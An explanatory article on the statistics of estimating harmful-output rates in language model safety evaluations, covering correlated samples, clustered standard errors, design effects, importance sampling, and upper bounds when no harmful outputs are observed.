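# Estimating rates of harmful outputs from correlated samples in language model evaluation

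## What an average over samples estimates

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends. The same request for a phishing email, sent 100 times, may therefore produce 99 refusals and one usable email. To estimate how often harmful outputs occur, safety evaluators usually sample many outputs, have a person or a classifier mark each one as harmful or harmless, and report the harmful fraction.

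The fraction of sampled outputs that are harmful is an average over random draws, and the standard results about such averages assume that the samples are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about another. Samples from language models often aren't independent, because several answers share a prompt, several turns share a conversation, or a search procedure makes each new output by editing the previous one. The failures being measured may also be very rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in a million outputs will almost certainly not appear in an evaluation of that size, but will almost certainly occur in use.

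### Three harm rates

The harm rate is the probability that an output counts as harmful, under a stated model, prompt distribution, decoding setting and judge. The decoding setting includes choices such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. The judge is the classifier, other model or person that decides whether an output is harmful. Changing any of these can change the harm rate, which is why Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue for establishing what quantity a reported rate estimates before comparing it with another. They found that published definitions of attack success rates were frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation.

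Even with the model, decoding setting and judge settled, at least three quantities go by the name of harm rate.

- **For one fixed prompt**, it is the probability that a fresh output to exactly that prompt is harmful. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. Estimating it takes repeated sampling from the same prompt, since a single output only gives a 0 or a 1.
- **Over a distribution of prompts**, it is the average of those per-prompt probabilities, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. One output from each of many randomly drawn prompts is enough to estimate it.
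- **Per conversation**, it is the probability that at least one response in the whole exchange is harmful.

Suppose an evaluator takes two opening prompts, A and B, and runs ten two-turn conversations from each, for 40 outputs in all. The first response to A is harmful in four of the ten conversations, and the second response is harmful in those four and two others. No output in the B conversations is harmful. The first-turn harm rate is 4/10, or 40%, for A and 4/20, or 20%, for both prompts weighted equally. The share of conversations with at least one harmful output is 6/20, or 30%. If real users send B nine times as often as A, weighting the prompts by use gives a first-turn rate of 4% from the same outputs.

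Real evaluations show gaps just as wide. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scripted three-turn conversations in which a user with a serious illness announces a plan to self-treat and keeps asking for medication guidance. Several different rates correctly summarize the results. An automated judge found unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first responses, 63.0% of second responses and 53.1% of third responses. The rate across all 12,000 responses was 47.5%, but 71.6% of the conversations contained at least one unsafe response.

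The conversation figure also shows that failures are correlated. About 87% of conversations would have contained an unsafe response if the three turns had failed independently at the rates above, and 63% if every failing conversation had failed on the second turn. The observed 71.6% is nearer the lower figure, so unsafe responses cluster in the same conversations, partly just because some models fail far more than others. Jamil and Schmitt ran each dialogue once per model, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it, so their data cannot give the per-prompt rate at an ordinary temperature. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety on the first turn did not reliably predict behaviour in long conversations for three open models, and the pattern held across random seeds.

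The choice of denominator also matters for production traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared for around 0.07% of users active in a given week but in only 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference that comes from counting people instead of messages. These figures measure signals from users, not harmful outputs, but the choice of denominator affects rates of harmful outputs in the same way.

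Scoring only the best of several attempts also changes the estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier comparison of two jailbreaking methods (techniques for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse), with reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The method with the higher rate drew 392 responses per prompt, and a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge. The other method drew one response per prompt, so the two rates measured different things. If a prompt has harm rate p, the chance of at least one harmful output in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% for p = 0.01 and K = 392.

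Their own rerun shows how an average can hide this. They took 100 harmful prompts and two Llama 2 chat models, and sampled 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 decoding settings. The chance that a single response was harmful stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the harm rate rose from practically zero to slightly more for many prompts and fell for others, so the mean hardly changed. For example, suppose one set has 100 prompts that each produce a harmful response 20% of the time, and another has 20 prompts that always do and 80 that never do. Both sets have an average harm rate of 20%, but after 49 tries per prompt, practically all the prompts in the first set have produced at least one harmful response, compared with only 20 in the second.

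Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the probability that at least one output is harmful when a model is sampled once on each of n different prompts. It equals 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the prompts, where p is a prompt's probability of producing a harmful output. If p is 0.001 for each of a thousand prompts, the aggregate risk is 63%.

Then there is the judge. If the true rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

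TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of truly harmful outputs that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. In one of their examples two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected reports are 0.6 and 0.46, because the errors fall differently. For rare harms the false positives take over. Take a true rate of 0.001 and a judge that catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The reported rate will settle near 0.011, eleven times too high, and more sampling only makes the evaluator more confident of the wrong number. From here on the judge's verdict will stand as the definition of harm, but a rate of one in a thousand means little unless the judge's false-positive rate sits well below that.

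### The law of large numbers, with and without independence

The estimate is the average of n scores, with each harmful output scored 1 and each harmless output scored 0. If the draws are independent and come from the distribution of interest, the average converges to the harm rate p as n grows, by the law of large numbers. The estimate is unbiased at any n, meaning it is right on average over repeated tests, and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the standard error is about 0.0001, a tenth of the harm rate, which is small enough for the estimate to be usable.

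When every draw is harmless, the average is zero, and plugging it into this formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. The usual fix is to find which harm rates could plausibly have produced this result. If the harm rate is p, the probability that n independent draws are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the harm rate. The strongest claim that a thousand independent harmless draws support at this confidence level is that the rate is below about 0.3%.

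A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its stationary distribution is the one that a step of the chain leaves unchanged: start with states spread that way, take a step, and they are still spread that way. The counterpart of the law of large numbers for such chains is the ergodic theorem. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, give a version that covers very general chains. In plain words, the average along one long run converges to the average under the stationary distribution if

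1. the chain has the distribution of interest as its stationary distribution, and
2. wherever the chain starts, it has some chance of eventually reaching every region that matters.

The averaged quantity must also have a finite mean, which a column of 0s and 1s always has. The theorem allows for exceptional starting points in infinite state spaces, but this hardly matters here because texts over a finite vocabulary with a length limit form a finite set. For finite chains, *Economic Networks* (2022) states that the law of large numbers holds, with the same limit from every starting point, exactly when the chain is ergodic.

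Roberts and Rosenthal give an example of a chain that breaks the second condition. It has three states, each with probability 1/3 under the stationary distribution. The chain moves at random between states 1 and 2, and state 3 leads only to itself. If state 3 is harmful, the harm rate under the stationary distribution is one third, but a run that starts in state 1 never reaches state 3, so its average stays at zero. *Economic Networks* gives a simpler example, a chain that never moves, so its average is always the value at its starting state. A chain that cycles through states 1, 2 and 3 in a fixed order does visit every state, so its average converges to the correct one third, even though the probability of being in state 3 at a given step never settles down.

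The second condition is usually easy to satisfy in theory, but the theorem puts no limit on how many steps the chain may need. A chain that can reach the harmful outputs in principle may need far more steps than is practical to run.

### Chains by design, and draws from the wrong distribution

Some samples are correlated by accident of the test, while others are correlated because they come from Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC draws samples using a random walk whose long-run distribution is a chosen target distribution. This is useful for safety evaluation because the target can differ from the model's own distribution. It can favour harmful or unusual outputs, so that the walk reaches failures more often.

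The best-known construction is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. From the current state x, a proposal rule suggests a new state y. The algorithm accepts the move with probability

min(1, [π(y) × q(y→x)] / [π(x) × q(x→y)]),

where π is the target weight of a state and q(x→y) is the probability that the rule, at x, suggests y. If the algorithm rejects the move, the chain stays at x and x counts again as the next sample. Only ratios of target weights appear, so nobody has to know the constant that would make the weights add up to one. For a distribution over all possible texts that constant is usually out of reach.

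Suppose a chain samples from two outputs, one safe with weight 3 and one harmful with weight 1, so that it should spend a quarter of its time on the harmful one. The proposal always suggests the other output. From the harmful output the ratio of weights is 3, so the chain always moves. From the safe output the ratio is 1/3, so the chain moves one time in three. In the long run, the flow from safe to harmful is 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 per step and the flow back is 1/4 × 1 = 1/4, so the shares stay constant. If the proposal instead suggests the harmful output only half the time when the chain is at the safe one, the q terms raise the acceptance probability there to 2/3. The flow is then 3/4 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/4, as before, so the shares don't change.

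A chain with a deliberately tilted target has an obvious drawback: its average converges to the harm rate under the tilted distribution, which nobody asked about. Importance sampling repairs this. It means drawing from another distribution (here too the name for it is the proposal) and reweighting each draw to estimate an average under the original one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the identity for a model's completions:

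average of f under the model = average of w × f under the proposal, where w = (probability under the model) / (probability under the proposal).

For a harm rate, f is 1 for a harmful completion and 0 otherwise. We can compute the numerator of w because the model's probability for a completion is the product of its token probabilities.

Suppose a model gives a harmful output with probability 0.001, and a modified version gives the same output with probability 0.5. An evaluator draws 1,000 outputs from the modified version and gets about 500 harmful ones. Each harmful output has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001, which matches the original model's rate. The standard error is about 3% of that rate. Sampling directly from the original model would take roughly a million draws to get the same standard error.

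The proposal must be able to produce every harmful output that the model can produce. Suppose the harm in this example were split between two outputs, each with probability 0.0005, and the proposal produced one of them half the time and the other never. The estimate would then settle at 0.0005, half the true rate, with a misleadingly small error bar, because reweighting can't account for an output that never appears. A milder and more common problem is that the proposal produces some harmful outputs too rarely. Those outputs carry very large weights, so the estimate is too low in most tests and far too high in a few.

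### What correlation costs

Correlation harms an average in two ways, which need different remedies. The average is biased if the chain has not yet reached its target. Once the chain has reached it, the average is still noisier than one from the same number of independent draws. *Dynamic critical behavior of cluster algorithms for 2D Ashkin-Teller and Potts models*, a statistical physics paper, calls these problems initialization bias and autocorrelation in equilibrium, and treats them as distinct, each with its own time scale.

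A chain with two states, safe and harmful, can show both. At each step, the chain keeps its current state with probability 0.98. With probability 0.02, it draws a new state independently of the current one, harmful with probability 0.001 and safe otherwise. The harm rate under its stationary distribution is 0.001, and the correlation between consecutive steps is 0.98. The chance of moving from safe to harmful in one step is 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002. The chain runs for 100,000 steps.

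**Noise.** Autocorrelation is correlation between samples drawn at different steps of the same sequence. Write ρ(k) for the correlation between samples k steps apart, and σ² for the variance of a single sample. For a long run started from the stationary distribution, the variance of the average is close to

σ² × τ / n, with τ = 1 + 2 × (ρ(1) + ρ(2) + ρ(3) + …).

The factor τ is the integrated autocorrelation time. Dividing n by τ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent samples whose average would have the same variance. In the two-state chain, ρ(k) is 0.98^k, so the sum has a closed form and τ = (1 + 0.98)/(1 − 0.98) = 99. The effective sample size of 100,000 steps is therefore about 1,010. The standard error of the average is 0.001, as large as the rate itself, whereas 100,000 independent outputs would give a standard error of 0.0001.

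Conventions for τ differ by a factor of two, and mixing them makes the variance wrong by that factor. *Monte Carlo Methods for the Self-Avoiding Walk* includes a factor of ½ in the definition, which would make τ here 49.5 and the variance 2τσ²/n. τ also depends on the function being averaged, as *Autocorrelation analysis & convergence*, a tutorial for the Python sampling package emcee, stresses. In a chain over texts, sentence lengths may become nearly uncorrelated with their early values within a few steps, while the texts stay harmful, or harmless, for thousands. An effective sample size computed for another quantity therefore does not apply to the harm rate.

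Clustered standard errors serve a similar purpose when the correlation comes from shared prompts instead of steps in a chain. They treat each group of related answers as a unit.

**Bias.** A chain mixes as it loses its dependence on its starting point and approaches its stationary distribution. Roberts and Rosenthal measure how far the chain is from that distribution by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The mixing time is the number of steps it takes for this distance to fall below some tolerance, whatever the starting point. For the two-state chain, the distance is multiplied by 0.98 at every step and takes 228 steps to fall below 0.01 from the worst starting point.

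That tolerance is too coarse for rare harms. A chain that starts in the safe state is within 0.001 of its stationary distribution before it takes a step, because the harmful state has a stationary probability of only 0.001. By the usual standard the chain has already converged, even though its probability of being in the harmful state is still zero. Estimating the rate of a one-in-a-thousand event requires a tolerance well below 0.001.

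The starting point biases the average by an amount that depends on whether it is safe or harmful. From a safe start, the expected average over 100,000 steps is below the true rate by a negligible 0.05%. From a harmful start, such as a chain seeded with a known jailbreak, the first episode adds about 50 extra harmful samples, which raises the expected average from 0.001 to 0.0015. Discarding the first thousand steps removes almost all of this bias. In a single long run, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as *Universality class of 3D site-diluted and bond-diluted Ising systems* notes for physics simulations, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√n and so eventually dominates. Adding more short runs does not reduce the bias. A thousand runs of 100 steps each, all from a safe start, also give 100,000 samples, but their expected average is only 57% of the true rate, and it stays there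 however many runs of that length are added.

The chain's expected number of harmful samples is 100, the same as for independent draws, but they come in clusters. In 100,000 steps the chain makes only about 2,000 fresh draws, of which about two are harmful, and each harmful episode lasts 50 steps on average.

| | 100,000 independent outputs | 100,000 steps of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful outputs | 100 | 100 |
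| Separate harmful episodes expected | about 100 | about 2 |
| Effective sample size | 100,000 | about 1,010 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Chance of no harmful output at all | less than 1 in 10^43 | about 13.5% |

Roughly one in seven evaluators running this test would see no harmful outputs. Another 27% would see a single episode and report, on average, about half the true rate. An evaluator who sees none and applies the 3/n rule to 100,000 samples would claim 95% confidence in an upper bound of 0.00003, which is about 33 times below the true rate.

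Someone who knew how the chain works could calculate a much better bound: about 2,000 fresh draws without a hit give 3/2,000, or 0.0015, which does cover the true rate. Using the effective sample size instead gives 0.003, which is safe but looser. The effective sample size also accounts for the varying lengths of the episodes, which don't affect the chance of seeing no hits. Both corrections require the figure of 0.98, which can't be estimated from a run without hits. A column of 100,000 zeros has no variance, so its autocorrelation is undefined, and so is R-hat, a diagnostic that compares variation between chains with variation within them.

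## Many answers to the same prompts

The most common case of correlated samples is a safety benchmark that collects many answers to each prompt, such as 100 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model draws the answers to a prompt independently from the same distribution. If we know that a prompt has a harm rate of 10%, the next answer has a 10% chance of being harmful, whatever the earlier answers were. But the evaluator doesn't know each prompt's harm rate. The pooled 20,000 scores are therefore correlated, because a harmful answer is evidence that its prompt has a high harm rate, which makes harm more likely in the other 99 answers to it.

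The strength of the correlation depends on how much the prompts differ. If p is a prompt's harm rate and μ is the average of p over the distribution of prompts, the within-prompt correlation is

ρ = Var(p) / [μ × (1 − μ)].

The correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt is 0 when every prompt has the same harm rate, and 1 when each prompt produces harmful answers either always or never. If 15% of prompts produce harmful answers a third of the time and the rest never do, the average harm rate is 5% and ρ is about 0.3.

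### Why extra answers can't replace extra prompts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from the randomness of the answers. With N prompts and m answers to each,

variance of the average = [Var(p) + (average of p(1 − p)) / m] / N.

Extra answers per prompt shrink only the second term, and shrinking the first takes more prompts. In Miller's example, the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per prompt, two answers cut the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. The cut can never exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled.

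The design effect, which comes from survey statistics, puts the same fact into one number. It is the factor by which the correlation multiplies the variance of the average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

For 200 prompts with 100 answers each and a within-prompt correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. Dividing the 20,000 answers by 30.7 gives an effective sample size of about 650.

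| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Total answers | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 3.7 | 541 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 30.7 | 651 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 300.7 | 665 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 3.7 | 5,405 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |

With 200 prompts, the effective sample size cannot exceed 200/0.3, or 667. Ten answers per prompt are enough to reach most of that limit, and spending the other 18,000 answers on new prompts, also at ten each, gives about eight times as much information as spending them on the original 200. If 5% of the 20,000 answers from 200 prompts are harmful, treating them as independent gives a 95% interval of 4.7% to 5.3%. Correcting for the design effect widens it to 3.3% to 6.7%.

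Published correlations vary a lot. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which counts how often models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. A small correlation can reduce the effective sample size just as much when there are many answers per prompt. *AMEL* (2026), which studies how earlier messages sway a model's judgments, estimated a correlation of only 0.066 between answers about the same item, but with about 133 answers per item, its 8,387 calls were equivalent to about 870 independent ones. Repeated verdicts from a model acting as judge can add almost no information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item carried as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. None of these studies measured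 harmful outputs, so evaluators still have to estimate ρ from the benchmark they are using.

Temperature 0 pushes the correlation towards 1, because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked twenty models 225 questions about cultural values, 30 or 50 times each at temperature 0. The median within-question correlation was 0.985. Each model produced between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but the effective sample sizes were 214 to 296, or about one per question. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this can turn randomness in the answers, which resampling averages away, into differences between prompts, which resampling doesn't reduce. The harm rate at temperature 0 may also differ from the rate at the deployed temperature.

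Sampling repeated answers is still the only way to learn the harm rate of a single prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that per-prompt failure estimates on the AIR-BENCH safety prompts settled after about 20 to 50 samples, and suggests stopping once they do. That rule is risky for rare failures. A prompt with a harm rate of 1% gives 50 harmless answers in a row about 60% of the time, so its estimate would stay at zero and look settled. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), which drew 100 answers per prompt, reports estimates that were near zero after few samples and rose before they stabilized.

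### Miller's clustered standard error

The design effect needs a value for ρ and roughly equal numbers of answers per prompt. Miller's clustered standard error needs neither, because it takes the correlation directly from the scores. In this setting a cluster is one prompt with all its answers, and n is the total number of answers:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ over clusters Σ over pairs i ≠ j (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

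- **SE²(naive)** is the squared standard error that would be right if all n answers were independent.
- **s_i − s̄** is how far one answer's score (0 or 1) lies from the overall average s̄.
- **The product** of two such deviations is positive when both answers lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides.
- **The sums** add up these products for every pair of different answers to the same prompt, counting each pair in both orders, and then add the totals for all prompts. Pairs from different prompts don't enter, because the formula assumes that the evaluator drew the prompts independently.
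- **1/n²** is there because the average divides the total score by n, and variance scales with the square.

Suppose the overall average is 0.05. A prompt whose 100 answers are all harmful adds 9,900 products of 0.95², or about 8,935. A prompt with 100 harmless answers adds about 25. A prompt with exactly 5 harmful answers in 100 subtracts only 4.75, because its harmful rate equals the average. Almost all of the correction therefore comes from the few prompts that often produce harmful answers.

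When every prompt has the same number of answers, the formula gives almost the same result as averaging the answers to each prompt and computing an ordinary standard error from the 200 averages. Miller recommends this averaging for repeated answers and warns that a standard error pooled over all the answers is inconsistent, meaning that more data won't correct it.

The correction can be large. Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage. The clustered standard error was 1.10 times the naive one on RACE-H, 1.88 times on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP. Because variance is the square of the standard error, the naive calculation for DROP overstated the amount of information in the data by a factor of about nine.

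### The dispute over small evaluations

Miller's 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average score. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation fails with fewer than a few hundred data points.

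They tested it on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the model's true accuracy. For each experiment, they drew 100 values for that accuracy, evenly spread between 0 and 1, and generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) from each value. They then measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true value. With 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals from the central limit theorem had a coverage of 92.5%. Their coverage was even lower with fewer questions.

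A second experiment grouped the questions. Each group got its own accuracy, scattered around the model's overall accuracy, with a randomly drawn amount of scatter. Both the naive and the clustered intervals contained the true value too seldom when data were scarce. Their Bayesian interval was the only one that kept the right coverage across the different sizes. It works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of candidate values, one for the overall accuracy and one for the scatter between groups, from broad prior distributions.
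2. For each pair, calculate how probable the observed number of correct answers in every group would be. The formula is the beta-binomial, which assumes that the group accuracies follow a beta distribution.
3. Resample the candidate accuracies in proportion to these probabilities.
4. Report the range that holds the middle 95% of them.

This is importance sampling with the prior as the proposal. The same code works for repeated answers, with each prompt as a group and harm in place of correctness.

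The simulation favours the Bayesian method because the datasets came from the same prior that the method assumes, which by itself guarantees correct coverage on average. When Bowyer and colleagues generated accuracies from other distributions, the clustered Bayesian intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage. But the lowest of those distributions centres on about 17%, so none of the tests comes near a harm rate of one in a thousand. At that rate the method would have few candidates to work with, because only about ten of 10,000 drawn evenly between 0 and 1 fall below 0.001.

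The two papers disagree mainly about how to handle evaluations with a few dozen or a few hundred questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of examples, and Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on a calculation of statistical power. Miller is right that the correlation can be estimated directly from the data, without assuming a distribution of harm rates, but Bowyer and colleagues are right that the resulting interval is unreliable when there are few independent units. As a middle course, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends clustered standard errors with a correction for small samples. It cites simulations in which corrected standard errors performed better than bootstrapping (re-estimating from random resamples of the data). Didenko and colleagues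 cite a rule of thumb from econometrics that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters.

For rare harms, even 200 prompts can be too few, because the accuracy of the interval depends on how many of them ever produce harm. Suppose 4 of the 200 prompts always produce harm and the other 196 never do. The estimate is 2%, and the clustered standard error gives an interval of about 0.1% to 3.9%. An exact binomial interval for 4 failures in 200 prompts is about 0.5% to 5.0%. The clustered interval is too low at both ends, including the upper end, which matters most in a safety test.

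### When no answer is harmful

Now suppose that all 20,000 answers are harmless. The clustered standard error is zero and we cannot estimate ρ, but the 3/n rule still gives an upper bound. The bound depends on which harm rate we want to estimate.

| Quantity | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Average harm rate over these 200 prompts | 0.015% |
| Highest harm rate of any of these 200 prompts | 3% |
| Average harm rate over the distribution that the prompts came from | 1.5% |

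The first bound is the 3/n rule with n = 20,000. It holds even if the prompts have different rates, because for a given average rate, getting no harmful outputs is most likely when all the prompts have the same rate. The second bound is 3/100, since each prompt has only 100 answers.

For the wider distribution, the worst case is that some prompts always produce harm and the others never do. One answer would then show which kind a prompt is, and the other 99 would add nothing, so the bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. This is a hundred times weaker than the first bound, but it doesn't require a value for ρ. Assuming a value can give a tighter bound. With ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size gives 0.46%, and the beta-binomial gives 0.16%. If none of the answers are harmful, the data can't be used to check either assumption.

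The 1.5% bound also requires 200 independently drawn prompts, so paraphrases of the same request don't count separately. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, builds about 45 question variants from each underlying rule. Scores on variants of the same rule had an average correlation of 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40. If the 200 safety prompts were 20 requests in ten wordings each, and all wordings of a request gave the same result, the bound would be about 14%. None of these bounds covers kinds of prompts that the benchmark's distribution leaves out, and forecasting failures in deployment requires further assumptions.

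Showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 2,995 independent trials without a failure, according to the exact calculation in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026). In the worst case, all answers to the same prompt have the same outcome, so each prompt counts as only one trial and the evaluation needs about 2,995 different prompts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks instead how far a clean result should shift the odds between two candidate harm rates, one half the other. For 520 independent prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, the odds move towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the candidates are 1% and 0.5%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur's formula assumes that trials are approximately independent, and repeated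 answers to the same prompt are far from independent. Applied to all 20,000 answers, the formula would give a factor of more than 10^43 for 1% against 0.5%. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, the correct factor is 2.7.

### Software and mixed-effects models

Recent software handles repeated answers correctly if the evaluator picks the right function. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that reads a table with one row per answer and a column numbering the repeated answers to each prompt. Its function for clustered data is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the answers to each, and recomputes the average. The library also offers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals (two standard intervals for proportions), but these assume independent scores, so they would be far too narrow on 20,000 pooled answers.

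The cluster bootstrap can't give a useful upper bound when no answer was harmful, because resampling zeros gives only zeros. A simple alternative is to score each prompt 1 if any of its answers was harmful and 0 otherwise, and compute the Clopper-Pearson interval from the 200 scores. If all 200 scores are 0, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 1.8%. This bounds the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful answer in 100 samples, and therefore also the average harm rate, which can't be larger than that share.

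Mixed-effects models represent the correlation explicitly. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, writes each score as an overall mean plus an effect for the model, a random effect for the cluster, a random effect for the question, and noise. The variances of the random effects show how much of the variation comes from clusters and from individual questions. The method agrees with Miller's formula if every pair of scores in a cluster has the same covariance, but the two can differ if some clusters are much more correlated than others, because the mixed model uses one pooled value. Rare harms are likely to be uneven in this way, with a few prompts that often produce harmful outputs and many that never do.

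The design in that paper has one score per model and question. Repeated answers need another random effect for each combination of model and prompt, since a prompt may be a weak spot for only one model. Fitting a mixed model can also miss real clustering. When Mandujano Reyes first fitted one to simulated 0/1 scores that were weakly clustered, the software estimated both random-effect variances as zero. The final version computed Miller's formula directly and found clustered standard errors about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones in three settings. It therefore makes sense to compute Miller's standard error alongside any mixed model.

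Shared prompts help when comparing two models, because a prompt that is hard for both raises both harm rates and largely cancels out of the difference. *Who Gets Named* points out that widening the error bars by the usual design effect would then be a correction in the wrong direction. It compares models by shuffling the outcomes among the answers to each prompt 20,000 times and counting how often the resulting gap is as large as the observed one. This test can show that two models differ on the benchmark's prompts, but it gives no error bar for the difference on new prompts, because every shuffle uses the same prompts.

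## Long conversations and connected agents

Messages in the same conversation are correlated because the model conditions each new message on the earlier ones. An evaluator who wants 10,000 messages could run 1,000 conversations of ten messages each, or one conversation of 10,000. The single long conversation fails in practice. Language models do generate text as a Markov chain, and by the ergodic theorem, one long run of a suitable chain is enough to estimate an average under its stationary distribution. But the prompt's influence may take far too long to fade, and the stationary distribution doesn't describe the conversations people have.

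### The context window as the state

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole context window as the state of a Markov chain. The context window is the text that the model can read at once, up to a maximum of K tokens. The state has to include all of this text because the next state of a Markov chain depends only on the current one, and the next token can depend on something thousands of tokens back. At each step the model draws a token and adds it to the end of the window. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out.

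The toy example has two possible tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible states. From the window 011, the chain can move only to 110 or 111. After three steps, every token in the original window has been replaced, so the chain can be in any of the eight full windows. Windows with one or two tokens occur only at the start, since the text never gets shorter.

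The proof that this chain has a unique stationary distribution relies on the softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. At any temperature above zero, the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any full window can follow any other within K tokens. The chain has no region where it can get stuck and no fixed cycle, so it converges to the same distribution from every prompt.

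### What the convergence bound guarantees

Zekri and colleagues also bound how fast the chain converges. Let ε be the smallest probability, over all pairs of full windows, that K more tokens turn the one into the other. After n tokens, for n of at least K, the probability of being at any particular window differs from its stationary probability by at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows' worth of text generated so far.

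The formula comes from comparing two starting windows for a given target window, the one most likely to lead to it and the one least likely. Over the next K tokens, every start has a probability of at least ε of moving to each of these two windows. This lowers the highest probability of reaching the target and raises the lowest, so the gap between them is multiplied by at most 1 − 2ε. The −1 in the exponent allows for the first K tokens, in which a short prompt grows into a full window. Until the model has produced 2K tokens, the bound equals 1 and gives no information, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

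With a window of three tokens and ε = 0.01, the bound falls below 0.01 after 687 tokens. For a realistic model, ε is far smaller. A vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens give T^K possible full windows. The probabilities of moving to them from any one window add up to 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1/T^K. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, which makes 1/T^K about 10^−9628.

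| Window length K | ε | Tokens before the bound falls below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 687 |
| 2,048 | 10^−6 | about 4.7 billion |
| 2,048 | 10^−9628, the largest possible for GPT-3 | more than 10^9631 |

The middle row uses a value of ε that Zekri and colleagues chose for a plot. That value is impossibly large for a model of GPT-3's size, and even with it the guarantee would require billions of tokens. The guarantee is weaker still for the many current models whose context windows are hundreds of times longer than GPT-3's.

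Even 10^9631 tokens would not be enough to determine the harm rate, because the bound applies to each window separately. Harmful text is spread over an enormous number of windows, each with a negligible probability, so knowing each probability to within 0.01 gives us no information about their total.

The bound is extremely loose, so it doesn't show that real models mix slowly. A model that picked every token uniformly at random would reach its stationary distribution exactly after 2,048 tokens, even though it would have the largest possible ε and the last row of the table would apply to it. A standard coupling argument gives a better bound for random tokens but not for language. Even under the generous assumption that half of the next-token probability is the same after every possible text, the argument guarantees only that two runs from different prompts can be made to agree on each token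 with probability at least one half. The runs become indistinguishable only after agreeing on 2,048 tokens in a row, and the guaranteed chance of that in any one stretch is about 10^−617.

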